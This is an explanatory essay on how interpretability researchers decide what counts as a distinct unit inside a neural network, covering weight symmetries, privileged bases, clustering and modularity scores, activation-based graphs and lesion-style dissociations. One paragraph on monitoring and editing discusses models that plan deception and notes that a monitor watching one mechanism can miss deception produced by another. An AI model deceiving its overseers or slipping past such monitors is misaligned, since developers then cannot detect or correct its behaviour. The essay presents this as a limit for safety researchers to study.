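# Criteria for individuating units of computation inside neural networks

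## What would make part of a network a distinct unit?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets by repeated correction on examples. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, describe networks as having parts such as modules, features, circuits and mechanisms. They may say that a part detects dogs, copies a name from earlier in a sentence, or makes a chatbot refuse a request. "Unit" here means any such part, whether it is a group of neurons, a direction, a subgraph or a portion of the weights. A criterion for individuating units is a rule for deciding whether something inside a network counts as one unit, several, a fraction of one, or none.

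Researchers often don't state their rule for what counts as a distinct unit. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) complain that the field talks a great deal about mechanistic understanding but often doesn't define the basic causal units behind it. This matters because researchers choose a unit before they begin an analysis, and a poor choice can ruin the analysis. For example, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that inspecting neurons one by one reveals little about a network that spreads its information across many neurons.

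### What a network consists of

The simplest networks are stacks of layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each output number belongs to one neuron, and the whole list of outputs for a given input is the layer's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from input to input. In a layer of d neurons, each activation is a point in a d-dimensional space. The neurons are the axes of that space, and any other direction is a weighted mixture of neurons.

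Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out its arithmetic. Every position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream h, which each layer ℓ updates in two steps:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The attention block, Attn, moves information between positions. It runs several attention heads in parallel and sums their outputs. The MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") is a small network of the kind just described, with one hidden layer of neurons, and works on each position separately. Because every block only adds to the stream, the vector at any depth equals the initial input vector plus one contribution from each head and each MLP block so far.

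That additive form invites an obvious experiment, which is to take a contribution away and see what changes. This is ablation. Mueller and colleagues give the general formula for the effect of a part z on some measure m of the output, such as the probability of the right answer:

effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here z₁ is the value that z takes naturally on the input x, and "do" means that the experimenter sets z to a replacement value z₂. The result can depend on whether z₂ is zero, the average of z over many inputs, or the value of z on some other input. If zero is far from anything the part ever produces, some of the measured damage comes from the unusual value and not from the loss of the part.

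### Parts, variables and mechanisms

Disagreements about how many units a network has often arise because people are counting different kinds of thing.

Some researchers treat physical parts, such as neurons, heads and layers, as the units. The architecture fixes these parts, so they are easy to list, but the list may not be informative. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, observe that layers, channels and attention heads divide a network structurally, but that nobody has shown these boundaries to coincide with meaningful ones. Groups of neurons are also candidates, and a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets.

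Others count the variables that a network represents, which they call features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, often a direction, whose activation predicts the presence of some concept and is causally relevant to it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit more broadly, as a smaller part of a network that can have an independent meaning. Any function that turns the input into a single number may qualify. There are infinitely many such functions, so counting units under this definition requires a further rule.

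Counting neurons and counting features give different totals because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are almost at right angles. A network can use these directions to store features, with some interference between them, and each neuron axis then overlaps with several feature directions. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can also appear in networks that have enough neurons for all their features. Methods that assume superposition, such as sparse autoencoders, can also find interpretable directions in networks without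 it.

A third group treats mechanisms, the operations that turn some variables into others, as the units. A complete list of features would not show how the network computes one feature from another. Researchers usually describe a mechanism as a circuit, a subgraph of the network's components said to be responsible for a given behaviour. Another approach divides up the weights, on the grounds that they transform the variables. A mechanism may span many layers and share an MLP block with many other mechanisms.

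### Near-decomposability

Most of these proposals rest on an idea that Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, set out in 1962. Simon imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, thick walls between the rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within each room reach nearly the same temperature after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is uniform throughout the building. In a matrix of the rates of heat flow between cubicles, with the cubicles sorted by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal and the entries outside the blocks are small.

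Simon called a system nearly decomposable if each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. In his example of a building, the rooms are units because interactions inside them are much stronger than interactions between them, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperature.

Near-decomposability comes in degrees, in neural networks as in other systems. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) recounts how Simon's successors in the philosophy of science, including William Wimsatt, placed systems on a continuum from fully decomposable to fully integrated. What counts as a unit, in networks too, also depends on how weak an interaction must be before we ignore it. If a chemist ignores every bond weaker than a covalent one, the units are molecules, but with a lower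 threshold they are clusters of molecules.

A particular network may also be too integrated to decompose. Lee and colleagues therefore treat decomposability as a property that a trained network may or may not have, rather than something a procedure can always produce. Their definition, which covers classifiers, requires the components together to reproduce the original network's decisions near the boundaries between classes, where small changes to the input change the answer. Each component must also be appreciably smaller than the whole network and overlap little with the others, since otherwise copies of the entire network would qualify. In their experiments, language transformers largely met the first requirement, but vision models often failed it.

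Applying Simon's idea directly to a network requires an equivalent of his heat-flow coefficients. The weights seem the natural choice, but networks with very different weights can compute the same function, so weights don't characterize the function the way a rate of heat flow characterizes a wall.

### Changes that leave the function intact

Two successive linear layers with no nonlinearity between them compute W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix g, replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input, because g⁻¹ and g cancel. The activations between the layers, however, may be very different. A coordinate that represented one quantity before the change can represent a mixture of many afterwards, and nothing in the computation makes the old coordinates more correct than the new ones.

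ReLU removes most of the freedom to change a layer's weights without changing the network's output. The remaining changes are reordering neurons along with their weights and rescaling neurons by positive factors. Rescaling works because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for every positive α. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α therefore leaves the next layer's input the same.

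Rotating the inputs to a ReLU layer can change its outputs in a way that a matrix in the next layer cannot undo. In a layer of two neurons, for example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0) and (0, −1) into (0, 0). If the space is rotated by 45 degrees before ReLU is applied, the inputs become (1.41, 0) and (0.71, −0.71), and ReLU turns them into (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0). To recover the original outputs, the matrix would have to send (1.41, 0) to (1, 0) and (0.71, 0) to (0, 0). No matrix can do both, because the first vector is twice the second, so any matrix that sends the second to (0, 0) also sends the first there.

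Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) proved the general result in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that the invertible matrices one can carry across a ReLU layer are exactly the combinations of reordering and positive rescaling. They also proved that any finite set of directions preserved by all of these changes must lie along the neuron axes. The table lists the corresponding changes in other parts of a network, most of them from Zhao, Walters and Yu's (2025) survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

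| Place in the network | Changes that keep the function | What they single out |
|---|---|---|
| Between two linear layers | Any invertible matrix | No direction |
| ReLU neurons | Reordering, positive rescaling | The neuron axes |
| Tanh neurons (an S-shaped nonlinearity) | Reordering, flipping of signs | The neuron axes |
| Inside one attention head, where two matrices together decide which positions attend to which | Any invertible matrix, applied to one and undone in the other | The head, but no direction within it |
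| Heads in one attention block | Reordering | Each head |
| Residual stream | Any rotation, if the normalisation steps treat all directions alike | No direction |

These changes work for any weights, but some networks allow additional ones. For example, if a ReLU neuron never fires on any input, its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the network's output. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) classes this as an accidental symmetry.

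A space has a privileged basis when the computation treats its coordinate axes differently from other directions. The hidden layer of an MLP block has one because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Some evidence suggests that this affects what networks learn. Godfrey and colleagues measured the share of units in ResNet-50, an image classifier, that matched a human concept, then repeated the measurement along rotated axes. The share fell under rotation, but it did not fall in models without a nonlinearity at the point of measurement. Studying single neurons is therefore justified in some layers but not in others.

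The residual stream should have no privileged basis, since every block takes input from it and adds output to it through matrices that could absorb a rotation. In practice it often behaves as though it had one. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and found that, in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. A feature along a random direction would instead be spread thinly over all the coordinates. When they rotated every matrix in the model, the loss (the model's prediction error) barely changed, and models trained with random rotations built in performed as well as the ordinary one. The function therefore does not need the special coordinates. They were probably caused by Adam, a training algorithm that treats the stored coordinates as special by adjusting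 the step size for each weight separately. The follow-up *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation, since small models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent showed no such coordinates. This evidence suggests that a criterion that picked out the extreme coordinates as units would be detecting an effect of the optimiser.

### Six tests for a criterion

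*Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends treating any division of a network into features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. Six tests make this recommendation specific enough for researchers to compare criteria as different as a modularity score and a circuit.

A criterion should divide a given network into units in only one way, apart from trivial relabelling. Statisticians call this property identifiability. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) show in *Position* how easily this fails. Suppose an encoder r compresses data x into a few coordinates, a decoder q rebuilds the data, and the only score is the error ‖x − q(r(x))‖². Inserting any invertible function a after the encoder and its inverse before the decoder leaves the error unchanged. So if one solution has a coordinate for speech and another for music, there is another solution that blends the two and has the same error.

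The next requirement is *invariance to function-preserving changes*. Pal and Rai (2026) state the principle behind it in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, which concerns estimating a network's uncertainty. A quantity that changes when the function does not is a property of the particular parameters chosen to represent that function. They showed that a standard method assigned different uncertainties to networks with identical predictions. A criterion that finds four modules before a function-preserving rescaling and six after it has the same defect. The requirement applies only to changes that redescribe the same computation, like those in the table, and not to every pair of networks with matching outputs. Two networks can compute the same function differently, one by looking up stored answers and the other by arithmetic, and a criterion that had to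 find the same units in both could not reveal anything about how they work internally.

*Stability across seeds and settings* can be tested in two ways. The first is to rerun the method on the same network with a different random seed or setting, so that any disagreement comes from the method. The second is to retrain the network from a new random start, in which case the networks themselves may differ. Godfrey and colleagues took the second approach, joining the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another and allowing only reordering and positive rescaling of neurons at the join. Accuracy fell by less than about 10 per cent at most layers, but it was still clearly lower than with a join that could mix neurons freely, so neurons from different training runs are not the same neurons in a different order.

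A criterion should also do better than a random baseline. Anyone who searches through enough directions or subgraphs will find something that looks orderly, and Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automated scores for how well a verbal label explains a feature can be high even for random structure. Suitable baselines include a network with random weights and a random group of the same size as the proposed unit.

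The fifth test is *causal effect*. Activations in some layer may perfectly predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request without causing the refusal, because an earlier layer causes both. Only an intervention can show whether the activations affect the refusal. Researchers do not always distinguish prediction from causation. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the reported evidence supports.

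The final criterion is *specificity to a function*. Ablating an entire layer will impair almost any ability one measures, so the impairment is weak evidence of what the layer is for. Labels for neurons can go wrong in a similar way. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the score is the share of pictures activating the neuron that fit the label, "animal" does as well as "pet". If the score is instead the share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron, "dog" does as well as "pet". Of the 18 scoring methods they tested, only five reliably penalised both labels that were too broad and those that were too narrow.

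Individual ReLU neurons pass only some of these tests. Anyone can list them, and each remains recognisable after reordering or rescaling. In ResNet-50, they matched human concepts more often than rotated axes did. But they do not recur from one training run to the next, and the polysemantic ones are not specific to any one thing.

### What monitoring and editing take for granted

The question has practical consequences for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Proposals to monitor the part of a model that plans deception, or to delete the part that holds dangerous knowledge, assume that such a part exists. If two separate mechanisms can produce the deception, a monitor on one will miss deception produced by the other. If the part that holds the knowledge also serves some harmless purpose, deleting it will damage that too. Researchers disagree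 about whether safety work needs units that really exist or only useful ones.

How strict a criterion must be depends on what the unit will be used for. Joshi and colleagues argue that a simple yes-or-no classifier, such as an alarm that reads a model's activations, can work despite any invertible linear mixing of the underlying variables, because a straight boundary can still separate the two classes. Steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction, may need only the right group of related variables, while editing a piece of knowledge requires each variable on its own.

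Barez and colleagues discuss the harder task of verifying that a model lacks a capability. Behavioural tests can show only that a capability is present. An internal search could in principle show that it is absent, but only if the inventory of units included everything relevant. They also warn that finding a mechanism and confirming its causal role does not guarantee control over the behaviour, in part because other components sometimes compensate when one is removed.

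## Can units be read off the pattern of connections?

The simplest way to apply Simon's idea of near-decomposability to a neural network is to treat the size of each weight as the strength of an interaction. Several research groups have done this, using methods from network science, the study of systems such as friendships and web links, to search for clusters of neurons with strong connections within each cluster and weak ones between clusters. The search needs only the stored weights, so researchers don't have to choose a task, collect inputs or decide in advance what the units are for.

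### From weights to a graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) represents a network as a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the output scores. Edges join neurons in adjacent layers, and each edge's weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between the two neurons. The graph leaves out the biases. For convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the nodes are channels (all the neurons that share a filter), and an edge's weight is the sum of the absolute values in the slice of the filter that links two channels.

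The degree of a node is the total weight of its edges, and the volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its nodes' degrees. If W(X, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave X, the normalised cut of a division into groups X₁ to X_k is

n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k, rest)/vol(X_k)

Each term is the share of a group's connection weight that leads out of the group. The n-cut is zero if no edge connects different groups, and dividing it by k gives the average share over the groups. Without the division by volume, a split that cuts off one weakly connected neuron would often score best. The division makes a neuron on its own add 1 to the score, because all its edges lead outside its group.

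The other common score is modularity, or Q. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, argues that few edges between groups are not enough for a good division: there must be fewer than chance would produce. In the form that Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, use, the score is

Q = Σ [ l_s/L − (d_s/2L)² ]

The sum runs over the groups, where l_s is the edge weight inside group s, d_s is the group's volume, and L is the graph's total edge weight. The squared term is the share of edge weight expected inside the group if the edges were rewired at random while keeping every node's degree. Separate groups give a high Q and a low n-cut.

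A researcher using the n-cut chooses the number of groups, k, and gets k groups whatever the network is like, so the method can't show that a network is a single unit. Q allows any number of groups. Leaving the whole network as one group scores zero, and if no division scores higher, the network is a single unit by this measure. Newman calls such a network indivisible.

Consider a network with two inputs (x1, x2), two hidden neurons (h1, h2) and two outputs (y1, y2). The edges x1–h1, h1–y1, x2–h2 and h2–y2 have weight 1, and x1–h2 has weight 0.5. The obvious groups are {x1, h1, y1} and {x2, h2, y2}. Each has an internal weight of 2, which counts twice towards its volume because both ends of every internal edge are in the group. The crossing edge adds 0.5, so each volume is 4.5. The total weight L also happens to be 4.5. This gives

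n-cut = 0.5/4.5 + 0.5/4.5 = 0.22

Q = 2 × [2/4.5 − (4.5/9)²] = 0.39

In a network with thousands of neurons, nobody can check every division, and finding the one with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard. Filan and colleagues use a standard approximation, spectral clustering:

1. Put the edge weights in a matrix A and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. Compute the normalised Laplacian, I − D⁻¹A, where I is the identity matrix.
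3. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor.) Each eigenvector has one entry per neuron.
4. Treat a neuron's k entries as the coordinates of a point.
5. Group the points with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

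If a graph consisted of k completely separate pieces, all the neurons in a piece would map to the same point. Weak links between the pieces spread the points out a little. In the example, with k = 2, the first eigenvector has the same entry for every neuron, so it doesn't separate the groups. The second has entries of 0.40, 0.84 and 1 for x1, h1 and y1, and of −0.80, −0.67 and −0.80 for x2, h2 and y2, so k-means recovers the two groups. The entry for x1 is the closest to zero because x1 has an edge to the other group.

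K-means begins from randomly placed centres, so two runs on the same network may give different clusters. Filan and colleagues normally used 10 random starts but needed 100 for their largest networks, where the clustering was less stable.

### One function, two scores

Now multiply h2's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. This is one of the function-preserving changes that a ReLU network allows, so every input still produces the same output. The edges into h2 now have weights of 10 and 5, and the edge out of it has a weight of 0.1. The volumes become 9 and 25.2, and L becomes 17.1:

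n-cut = 5/9 + 5/25.2 = 0.75

Q = [2/17.1 − (9/34.2)²] + [10.1/17.1 − (25.2/34.2)²] = 0.10

The network now looks much less modular, although its computation is the same. The division into two with the lowest n-cut, 0.37, now groups x1 with x2, h2 and y2, and spectral clustering finds this division. The method therefore assigns x1 to different units in the two versions of the network.

The usual reply is to fix a normalisation, which means scoring only one standard version of each network. Filan and colleagues treat each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias as a vector, rescale it to length √2, and adjust the outgoing weights to compensate. In the example, this gives an n-cut of 0.26 and a Q of 0.37 both before and after the change to h2. The score no longer depends on how each neuron happens to be scaled, but it still varies with the choice of normalisation. Fixing the length of the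 outgoing weights at √2 instead gives an n-cut of 0.15 and a Q of 0.42. Both normalisations select the original two groups here, but they are not guaranteed to agree in a larger network.

Filan and colleagues introduced their recipe for an experiment in which they trained networks to be clusterable. Without it, training could have improved the score by rescaling neurons, which they say would not make the network more modular "in any real sense". They describe using it only there, so most of their other scores appear to depend on the scale that training happened to give each neuron. The exception is networks with batch normalisation, which standardises each channel's activations. For these, they adjusted the weights to account for the scaling that batch normalisation applies. They also compared networks with shuffled copies of themselves, but this does not remove the problem, because shuffling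 scatters the large weights that a rescaling concentrates on one neuron.

### What trained networks look like

Filan and colleagues ran the main early test of whether ordinary training produces clusterable networks. They used two null models. One was the same kind of network before training, with random weights. The other was the trained network with each layer's weights shuffled, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The shuffled version matters because a layer with a few large weights and many small ones can have a low n-cut however its weights are arranged.

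They divided each network into 12 groups. Their MLPs (here whole networks, not blocks of a transformer) had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified handwritten digits from MNIST. They also trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and a larger network, VGG, on small photographs from CIFAR-10. Some runs used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and some used pruning, which deleted 90 per cent of the weights. Each row of the table averages five runs.

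| Network | Dropout | Pruning | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Runs that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | No | No | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Yes | No | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | No | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | Yes | Yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | No | Yes | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Yes | No | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
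| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Yes | Yes | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Before training, the MLPs had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, so training made them more clusterable. Pruning lowered the score much further, but it lowered the score of the shuffled copies almost as much, so most of that drop comes from having fewer connections. Dropout had a clearer effect on how connections were arranged, tripling the gap between the pruned MLPs and their shuffled copies. Neither effect was general, since the small convolutional networks in the table were less clusterable than their shuffled copies, and the VGG networks were reliably more clusterable than theirs only when trained with both dropout and pruning.

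Penalties on the size of the weights, another routine part of training, had erratic effects. With one penalty, pruned MLPs had an average n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72. With another, some networks scored close to zero because a few small groups of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. The researchers judged that these scores did not reflect the bulk of the network, and retrained until they got a higher score.

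Each of six published classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was also more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. The margins were often small. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125 and its shuffled copies averaged 4.185, a difference of about 1.4 per cent. This difference is statistically strong only because the shuffled copies had nearly identical scores.

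These networks were much less cleanly divided than Simon's building. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection weight that crosses its boundary. In the most clusterable MLPs in the table, with both dropout and pruning, that share was about 70 per cent. Twelve equal groups chosen at random in a uniformly connected graph would have a share of about 92 per cent. Chance does not explain the groups, but a researcher who studied one in isolation would ignore most of its connection weight.

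The cause of the clustering is only partly clear. MLPs trained on random images with random labels, too many to memorise, were no more clusterable than untrained MLPs before pruning, and no more clusterable than their shuffled copies after pruning. When the set was small enough to memorise, all 10 networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Clustering therefore seems to come with learning something, rather than from the training procedure alone. The task also had some influence. When each image showed two digits side by side and the network had to add them, which it could do by processing the halves separately, the MLPs were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies than when both halves showed the same digit.

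Another experiment counts against the view that the groups correspond to parts of the task. Before training, the researchers gave each hidden neuron one of 10 random tags, then strengthened the initial connections between neurons with the same tag and weakened the others. After training and pruning, the MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for ordinary ones, and were just as accurate. A low n-cut can therefore result from an arbitrary choice made before training. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) added tests of whether the groups perform distinct subtasks, which cannot be determined from the weights alone.

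More recent results for ordinary networks are less encouraging. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, examined one weight matrix at a time. They measured C, the share of the squared weights that connect an input neuron and an output neuron in the same group, which would be about 1/k by chance with k groups. With two groups, C was 0.6 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 for Pythia-70m, a small language model, against 0.5 by chance. With more groups, C for Pythia-70m was close to chance, at 0.24 with four (chance 0.25) and 0.12 with eight (chance 0.125). They call such groups "highly enmeshed". The method may explain some of this, since the published algorithm groups the input neurons and the output neurons separately and has no step for pairing the two sets of groups. Mismatched pairs would push C towards chance even in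 a modular layer.

They then trained networks to form separate groups of neurons by adding a reward for high C to the training objective. They assigned neurons to groups arbitrarily, in equal blocks, because starting from groups found by clustering brought no lasting benefit. With four groups, two passes of further training were enough to raise C for Pythia-70m from 0.24 to 0.97.

One benefit of clustering was smaller circuits. On CIFAR-10, the researchers pruned every connection that did not help to recognise a given class. The remaining circuits had on average 61 per cent more parameters in an ordinary network than in a clustered one. The connections between groups made up only 0.37 per cent of the network, too few for their removal to explain the difference, so the clustered network must have organised its computation differently.

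Clustering did not make the groups more specialised. In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one group was both necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups in an ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. In Gemma, a language model that Golechha and colleagues trained on chemistry questions, hardly any group specialised in a type of question, with or without clustering, and the clustered version performed worse. A network can therefore gain separate wiring without gaining separate function. The researchers suggest that they may have looked for specialisation at the wrong level of detail.

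### How many groups?

Filan and colleagues divided networks into 12 groups, then tried other numbers of groups on 40 pruned MLPs. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, nearly every network divided more cleanly than all 320 of its shuffled copies. With two groups, none did, so a researcher who had tried only two would have reported that these networks have no modular structure.

The n-cut can't be used to choose k, the number of groups, because it is a sum of k terms and tends to grow as groups are added. For example, suppose we connect any two cards in a deck that share a suit or a value, so that each card has 12 edges within its suit and 3 to other suits. Dividing the deck by suit gives an n-cut of 4 × 3/15 = 0.8. Grouping the suits into two pairs gives a lower n-cut, 0.27, even though a deck doesn't naturally divide into two parts. A contributor to an AI alignment research forum proposed counting a number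 of groups as natural only if a single division has the lowest n-cut for that number. This rule accepts four groups but rejects two, because the three ways of pairing the suits have the same n-cut. In neural networks, however, the rule would accept almost every k, because weights can take any value and exact ties hardly ever occur.

Another approach estimates the number of modules from the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian. A graph with four separate pieces has four eigenvalues of zero, and weak links between the pieces raise three of them only slightly, so a large gap separates the fourth eigenvalue from the fifth. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) counts modules this way in small networks that became modular when noise was added during training. The method suits networks that are already close to separable. In a heavily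 interconnected network, the eigenvalues may rise gradually, and the largest gap is then weak evidence of how many modules there are.

Q has a scale of its own, although it was supposed to avoid the choice of k. Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a ring of 30 cliques, each made of five nodes all joined to one another, with a single link from each clique to the next. The cliques are the obvious groups, and treating each as a group gives Q = 0.876. Merging neighbouring cliques into 15 pairs gives 0.888, so maximising Q selects the pairs. In a ring of 20 such cliques, the single cliques would score higher. Whether two neighbouring cliques count as one unit or two therefore depends on how many other cliques are in the graph.

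The squared term in the formula causes this. As the graph grows, the number of links expected by chance between two small groups falls below one, so even a single link between them is more than expected and favours a merger. Fortunato and Barthélemy calculate that maximising Q can merge two groups joined by a single link if each has fewer than √(L/2) internal links, where L is the number of links in the graph. With a million links, that threshold is about 700. Much larger groups can also be merged if they share more links with their surroundings.

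Some versions of Q have a resolution parameter that can be adjusted to favour smaller or larger groups. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) reports that in realistic test graphs with known groups, often no setting of this parameter recovered the groups. A high Q also doesn't prove that a graph has structure, because random graphs can score highly by chance. Like the n-cut, Q has to be compared with its value in random graphs of the same size.

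### Graphs built from activity

Contributors to alignment forums make a more basic objection: scores based on weights miss the kind of modularity that people care about. They see modules as parts that exchange little information, and argue that weights are a poor guide to how much information passes. For example, a very negative bias can keep a ReLU neuron from ever firing, so its connections carry no information, but a graph that leaves out biases still counts them in full. They also doubt that single neurons are the right nodes, since a polysemantic neuron may belong to several computations at once.

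Studies of language models have mostly built their graphs from the network's activity on real text. One advantage is that the rescaling that changed the n-cut has no effect on a graph of correlations, because multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 does not change how strongly they correlate with another neuron's. But the results depend on which inputs are chosen and what counts as an edge.

Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, found 15 to 20 neurons in the final MLP block of both GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M that had an unusually large effect on the prediction of rare tokens (words or word fragments). If these neurons formed a module, their activations should rise and fall together in groups. Liu linked neurons whose activations were correlated over 1,000 passages and applied the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between groups to raise Q. In GPT-2 XL, Q was 0.11 for the excitatory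 neurons and 0.07 for the inhibitory ones, compared with 0.09 for random sets of neurons. The results for Pythia-410M were similar. With so few neurons, the test could have missed weak grouping, but the results don't support the idea of a rare-token module.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, report clear modules in three Qwen2.5 models. They recorded how strongly each neuron responded to many text samples, then sorted neurons and samples together into K modules so that the neurons in a module respond strongly to its samples. Many of the modules matched recognisable topics. The modules also scored better than those found by standard clustering algorithms, but this comparison is less informative than it seems because only the researchers' method was designed to maximise the score. The method rewards modules of similar size, and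 the researchers set K in advance, at values from 5 to 20. It also requires each neuron to belong to exactly one module, so "decoupled" describes a condition that they imposed to simplify the problem. They acknowledge that a neuron may take part in further functions, and propose to look for these afterwards.

Graphs that link a model's parts to human skills have given conflicting answers. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, studied three models of the Llama 2 family. They linked skills to the question sets that require them, and used pruning to link each question set to the components that matter for answering it. They then removed the question sets, leaving direct links between skills and components, and ran the Louvain algorithm to find communities. The communities of skills did not match categories from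 psychology such as memory, language and social cognition, but the communities of components did have distinct mixtures of skills. However, retraining only the community associated with a skill gave no clear accuracy advantage over retraining a random set of components of the same size, and retraining the whole model worked best.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared the neurons that six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters use for 46 tasks. The tasks came from four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They estimated this effect by comparing two versions of a problem with different answers, and multiplying the change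 in a neuron's activation by the output's sensitivity to that neuron. The selected sets overlapped by an average of 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Clustering the tasks by overlap largely recovered the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Shared vocabulary within a domain does not explain the whole pattern, because GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else.

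The two teams used different models, nodes and edges, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Han and colleagues studied single neurons in larger, more capable models, while Bhandari and colleagues used pruning to judge coarser components. Han and colleagues also clustered tasks rather than neurons. Two tasks in the same domain still had mostly different top neurons, and the analysis leaves the great majority of neurons unassigned to any domain. The results are good evidence that related tasks share parts of the network, but they do not show where one unit ends and another begins.

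Correlation is also a weak basis for edges because it can link parts of a network that don't interact. The forum critics give the example of a network that counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture. If ducks usually cast shadows, the two counts will be correlated even if separate parts of the network compute them and exchange nothing. A graph of correlations would merge those parts into one module. The critics suggest setting one part's activations to values drawn independently of the input and measuring how much the other part responds. They had checked this only on a trivial thought experiment. It would also give up the approach's original attraction, which was that units could be found from the wiring alone, without intervening on the network.

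## Does separate damage show separate units?

Neuropsychologists have long inferred the parts of the mind from what patients can no longer do after brain damage. Researchers can use ablation to study a neural network in the same way, and more thoroughly, because they can restore the network and damage it again somewhere else.

### Single and double dissociations

Researchers often measure selectivity instead of damaging the network. A neuron is selective if it responds more during one task than during another. Selectivity is easy to measure, but a neuron may respond strongly during a task that the network would perform equally well without that neuron.

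A single dissociation occurs when damage impairs one task but spares another. This is weak evidence of separate parts, because the impaired task may demand more of a part that both tasks use. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with an injured knee who can walk but not run, even though both activities use the knee.

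A double dissociation adds a second case with the opposite pattern. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes two patients with reading disorders. Patient KT read regular words and made-up words perfectly, but only 47 per cent of irregular words, such as "pint". Patient WB read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. Neither kind of word is simply harder than the other, so many psychologists concluded that people have one mechanism for looking up whole words and another for applying spelling rules.

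A double dissociation can arise even when two tasks depend on the same resource. Suppose performance on task 1 falls steadily with damage, while performance on task 2 holds up until half of the resource is gone and then collapses. A lightly damaged network will do worse on task 1 than on task 2, and a heavily damaged one will do the reverse. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. Comparing the two networks on each task exposes it, because the more damaged network is worse at both. KT and WB do not fit this pattern, since each did better than the other on at least one task.

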